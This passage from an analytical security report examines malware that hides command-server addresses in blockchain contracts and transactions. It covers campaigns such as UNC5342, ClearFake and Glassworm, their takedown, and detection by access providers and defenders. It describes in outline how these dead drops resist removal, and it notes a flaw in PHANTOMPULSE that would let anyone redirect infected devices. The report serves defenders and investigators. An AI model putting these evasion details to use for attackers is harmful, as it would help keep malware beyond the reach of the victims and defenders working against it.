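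Published research may have taught others the technique, but publication alone seems a weak explanation for the rise. Google and Ransom-ISAC described the North Korean methods in detail in October 2025. However, researchers had been writing about ClearFake's smart contracts since 2023, and the average was still only about two writes a day in mid-2025.

Low fees allow frequent updates, but UNC5342 was already paying little more than a dollar per update before the rise, so cost is unlikely to have stopped attackers earlier.

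Pressure on ordinary hosting could have driven criminals to blockchains. ClearFake's operators made that move in 2023 after Cloudflare blocked their servers. In May 2025, Microsoft used a court order to act against about 2,300 domains behind Lumma Stealer, which SiteGuarding lists among the programs delivered through 14,000 hacked web pages. The timing fits the rise about as well as that of the AI models. But the group behind those pages seemed to stop in July 2025, and nobody has shown that other Lumma customers switched to dead drops.

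Better detection may have made the increase look larger than it was, though it probably does not explain all of it. The explanations can overlap, since a state group might have used AI to expand its campaigns. On the current evidence, state adoption and rentals explain more of the rise than AI does, and the role of open-weight models in particular is a guess.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

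Chainalysis probably already has some of the data needed to distinguish these explanations. It could publish the number of writes per operator each month, and count new contracts separately from updates to existing ones. Many new operators with their own code would support the AI explanation. A few established groups posting more often would support state adoption, while many contracts with identical code and a shared source of funds would suggest rentals.

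Analysts could also look for traces of AI in the code, for example by comparing the programs UNC5342 posted before July 2025 with later ones. Smart contracts are less useful for this because developers compile them before posting, which removes the comments that often reveal AI use.

A lack of AI traces in malware would be weak evidence that its author didn't use AI. Check Point Research first thought a team had built VoidLink, and learned that AI was involved only because the developer accidentally exposed planning documents. Even traces that reveal AI use will rarely show whether the author ran the model privately.

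Attackers' mistakes can provide more direct evidence. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that researchers still find exposed servers and leftover prompts in many AI-assisted attacks. In one ransomware case, an analyst at Expel suspected that the AI had invented the Bitcoin address. A made-up contract address in blockchain malware would be a similar clue, though a typing error could look the same.

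The best evidence would come from the operators' own computers and messages. Seized chat logs could show whether and when they discussed Kimi, Qwen or GLM. If they ran a model on their own computers, its files and perhaps a history of their prompts might still be there. If they used a hosting company, police could request any records it kept.

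## Whether the channels can be blocked or traced

Malware instructions stored on a public blockchain are themselves "nearly impossible to seize or take down", as Chainalysis writes in its summary, and Udinmwen repeated the claim in a TechRadar headline. But an attack also needs a way to infect a device, a company that lets the malware read the blockchain, and usually an ordinary server. Defenders can act against all of these, and in May 2026 they shut down a botnet that used a blockchain.

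### What defenders can remove

Only the operators can clear the data stored in a contract, and even they can't erase its history. ChainDrop, malware that compromised more than 440 npm packages in August 2026, read its server's address from an Ethereum contract. Netskope later found the contract still in place, although the operators had cleared the address. Websites that display blockchain records can put a warning on a malicious contract, as BscScan does for BNB Smart Chain, but Kojusner and colleagues note that the malicious activity can continue anyway.

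The initial infection is easier to stop than the blockchain channel. GitHub can delete a fake interview project and npm can withdraw a tampered package, which protects anyone who hasn't downloaded it yet. Chainalysis is right that dead drops survive such removals, because a device that is already infected no longer needs the project or package.

Defenders can also seize the server that controls the devices, but the operators can announce a new one for a dollar or so. By contrast, Unit 42's *The Permanent Threat*, an analysis of the rented botnet Aeternum, describes a less flexible program that sends its data to a Telegram account whose details are in plain text in its code. If Telegram closed the account, the operators would have to install a new version of the program to receive data from those devices.

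### The Glassworm takedown

Glassworm is a botnet that has targeted software developers since at least early 2025, through tampered code-editor extensions, npm and Python packages, and more than 300 GitHub repositories. Its operators posted server addresses in the memos attached to Solana transactions. This led some early reports to suggest that nobody could shut the botnet down, according to iTnews' *CrowdStrike, Google slay 'unkillable' Glassworm botnet targeting devs*.

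On 26 May 2026, nearly four months before the Chainalysis report, the security company CrowdStrike cut the botnet off from its operators with help from Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malicious internet activity. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* lists four channels that the partners disrupted at the same time: the Solana memos, the BitTorrent file-sharing network, the titles of Google Calendar events, and ordinary rented servers. If any had stayed open, the operators could have used it to rebuild the others. Infected machines now contact a harmless server run by CrowdStrike and can no longer receive the operators' instructions.

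CrowdStrike does not explain how it cut the Solana channel. The memos are still on the ledger, and Netskope's guide, written at least two months after the takedown, shows how to look one up. The partners may have taken over the server that the newest memo pointed to, or persuaded access providers to refuse the malware's lookups. Taking over the server would be the weaker fix, because operators who still held the wallet's key could post a memo pointing to a new server. But nobody appears to have reported Glassworm's return.

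The takedown also came late for many victims. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Information Security Buzz that the takedown gives defenders time but does not undo more than a year of password theft.

CrowdStrike thinks the operators are probably based in Russia. The malware shuts down on computers set up for Russia and several other former Soviet countries, and its source code contains comments in Russian. The company cautions that other criminals can copy this check and that an AI tool may have written the comments. It describes the operators as criminals, so the case doesn't show whether the same approach would work against a state group such as UNC5342.

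### Access providers as a point of control

Kojusner and colleagues found that UNC5342 and the operators of ClearFake both connected to BNB Smart Chain through intermediaries. ClearFake's script queries a computer that a third party runs as part of the network. UNC5342's malware uses companies that look up blockchain data for customers. In both cases a company can see the traffic and refuse to serve it.

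When Google contacted the companies that UNC5342 was using, some acted quickly, but several did not respond. Google did not name the companies or report whether the attacks stopped. JADESNOW, the group's downloader, requests some of its code from several companies at once, so that part of the attack could keep working if even one of them ignored the warning.

Other malware has even more alternatives. ChainDrop could use any of three access providers. APNIC's *Smargaft harnesses EtherHiding for stealthy C2 hosting* (2024) describes a botnet that carried 14 provider addresses. If each provider independently had a 90% chance of acting on a warning, the chance that all of them would act would be 73% for ChainDrop and 23% for Smargaft.

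Attackers could avoid these companies by running their own copy of the blockchain. Google had not seen either group do so, and describes it as expensive, slow to set up and easier to trace. The malware would also once again depend on a server that defenders could seize.

A provider can refuse lookups of one malicious contract without affecting users of other contracts. The contract's address is usually built into the malware, so if every provider on the malware's list refused, the operators would need another way to reach the infected device to change the address.

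According to 채, Chainalysis says that disabling UNC5342's route through three blockchains would take simultaneous action on all three. But the programs were all on BNB Smart Chain, so the route would have failed if the loader's two access providers for that chain had refused to serve it. The group could then have listed different providers in its next version, but that would have restored the route only for devices it infected later or could still reach.

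### Blocking blockchain traffic at work

Chainalysis considers it impractical to block all blockchain traffic because this would also disrupt wallets, exchanges and decentralized finance, which offers financial services through smart contracts. A company that provides these services could not work with such a block in place, but an accounting firm may have no employees who need to read a blockchain and could block the known access providers with little harm.

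As a compromise, Tech Jacks Solutions recommends blocking Ethereum access providers on all machines except developers' and raising an alert when someone requests an exception. But this exempts the people UNC5342 tries to infect. The measure would work better against ClearFake, whose fake update notices can reach any employee who visits a hacked website, though a company would also have to block BNB Smart Chain providers.

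For companies that manage their employees' Chrome browsers centrally, Google recommends blocking known blockchain access points and downloads of program files. It also recommends installing updates automatically and telling staff that any request to update Chrome by hand is a scam. Google writes that its management product can prevent the malicious download "entirely", and calls this the most direct way to stop the attack.

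Blocking downloads may work against fake browser updates, but it would do little against UNC5342 or ClickFix. UNC5342's victims run an interview project outside the browser, and the malware then loads code straight into memory. In ClickFix, the victim pastes a command into the computer.

### Finding infected devices

Raghuprasad advised companies in November 2026 to stop relying on fixed lists of malicious domains. Cisco Talos, his employer, recommends watching for unusual blockchain queries and examining device memory instead. A fixed list misses the malware's first connection, which goes to a legitimate access provider, and the operators may replace their server before its address is listed. Examining memory helps because malware can fetch and decode the server's address there without saving it to a file.

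Unusual queries are hard to identify. Netskope points out that malware uses the same reputable access providers as ordinary wallets, so an alarm based only on the destination would go off constantly. It suggests checking which program sent the query and what the reply contains.

Netskope treats a blockchain query from a wallet or browser as harmless, and writes that one from another kind of program "confirms malware". But ClearFake's script runs in the victim's browser, and developers who build blockchain software routinely use other programs to send such queries. The reply is better evidence than the type of program that sent the query. Ordinary software usually asks for something like a balance or a price, so a reply that decodes into a server address or a script is much harder to explain as legitimate.

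Domain lists can still help if companies keep them current. Analysts must first find the contract the malware reads, but they can then read it for free and block each new server soon after the operators post it. Aeternum's developer made this easier by deriving the encryption key from the contract's public address, which lets anyone decode the commands.

Elastic Security Labs found a more serious mistake in PHANTOMPULSE, a remote-control program that reads its server's address from a wallet's latest transaction. The program does not check who sent that transaction, so a defender could send one that directs every infected device to a safe server. Elastic calls this viable but does not report having done it. Rival criminals could use the same flaw to take over the devices. Neither tactic would work on Aeternum's contracts, which accept updates only from the wallet that controls them.

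PHANTOMPULSE also uses a blockchain dead drop, and its code shows strong signs of AI-assisted programming, such as numbered steps and unusually wordy status messages. It is unknown whether the AI or the human author left out the check.

Few of these measures have published results.

| Measure | Source | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting all of a botnet's channels at once | CrowdStrike | Infected machines stopped receiving the operators' instructions |
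| Warning access providers | Kojusner and colleagues | Some acted quickly and several did not respond |
| Detecting Aeternum with security software | Unit 42 | More than 29,000 detections by 4 June 2026 |
| Redirecting devices infected with PHANTOMPULSE | Elastic Security Labs | None, proposed only |
| Blocking access providers on most machines | Tech Jacks Solutions | None, recommended only |
| Setting browser policies | Kojusner and colleagues | None, recommended only |
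| Watching for unusual queries and examining memory | Raghuprasad | None, recommended only |

CrowdStrike and Unit 42's parent company sell security products and reported on their own work. Unit 42's number does not show how many infections its software missed.

### What permanent records give investigators

Every update is public and dated, which can help investigators connect campaigns. Chainalysis recommends following the operators' wallets, contracts, funding and update history. For example, payments linked the North Korean group's activity on Tron to its wallet on BNB Smart Chain, though they tied the group less firmly to known thefts.

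The way malware reads a contract can also link samples to each other. All three Aeternum samples that Unit 42 studied call a function with the same identifier to read their contracts, and analysts found more samples by searching for it. Because LenAI sells the source code, the identifier is evidence that a sample is Aeternum, but not of who is using it.

A contract's history can also help investigators trace old infections, because it may list every server the malware used and when the operators switched to each one. A company can search its stored network logs for connections to those servers, and police can ask a hosting company who was renting one of them in a particular week. The operators can't delete this history, as they could if they had kept the addresses on an ordinary web page.

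The ledger doesn't show who the victims are, because reading it leaves no public record. Logs from the services that provide access to the ledger might help, but a whole office can share one internet address, and malware that uses several services leaves each with only part of the evidence.

A takedown can produce a better count of infected machines. Those infected by Glassworm now contact CrowdStrike's server, so the company can see the internet addresses they connect from. CrowdStrike has asked organizations to search their logs for connections to that server, but it did not give the number of infected machines in its account of the takedown.

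### Action since September 2026

As of early December, no government, blockchain organization or access provider appears to have announced any action against dead drops in response to the Chainalysis report. The four governments' advisory on the North Korean fake interviews came out a day after the report, but it dealt with the group as a whole. The security industry has mostly offered advice, such as Raghuprasad's.

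Phillips (2026), in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks*, reported on 12 November that US authorities had removed another piece of malware, Gootloader, from more than 100 servers and seized US domain names used with it. The authorities blame Gootloader for ransomware attacks on at least 44 victims in the United States. Seizing domains would do less against malware that uses a blockchain dead drop, but removing the malware would work just as well, because a blockchain record can't infect a clean machine by itself.

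Access providers could probably do the most to block these channels with the least effort, by sharing a list of malicious contracts and refusing to look them up. They would need a way to correct mistakes, since a wrong entry could cut off an honest business. Some providers may already be doing this without announcing it, because they gain little from telling customers that malware used their service.
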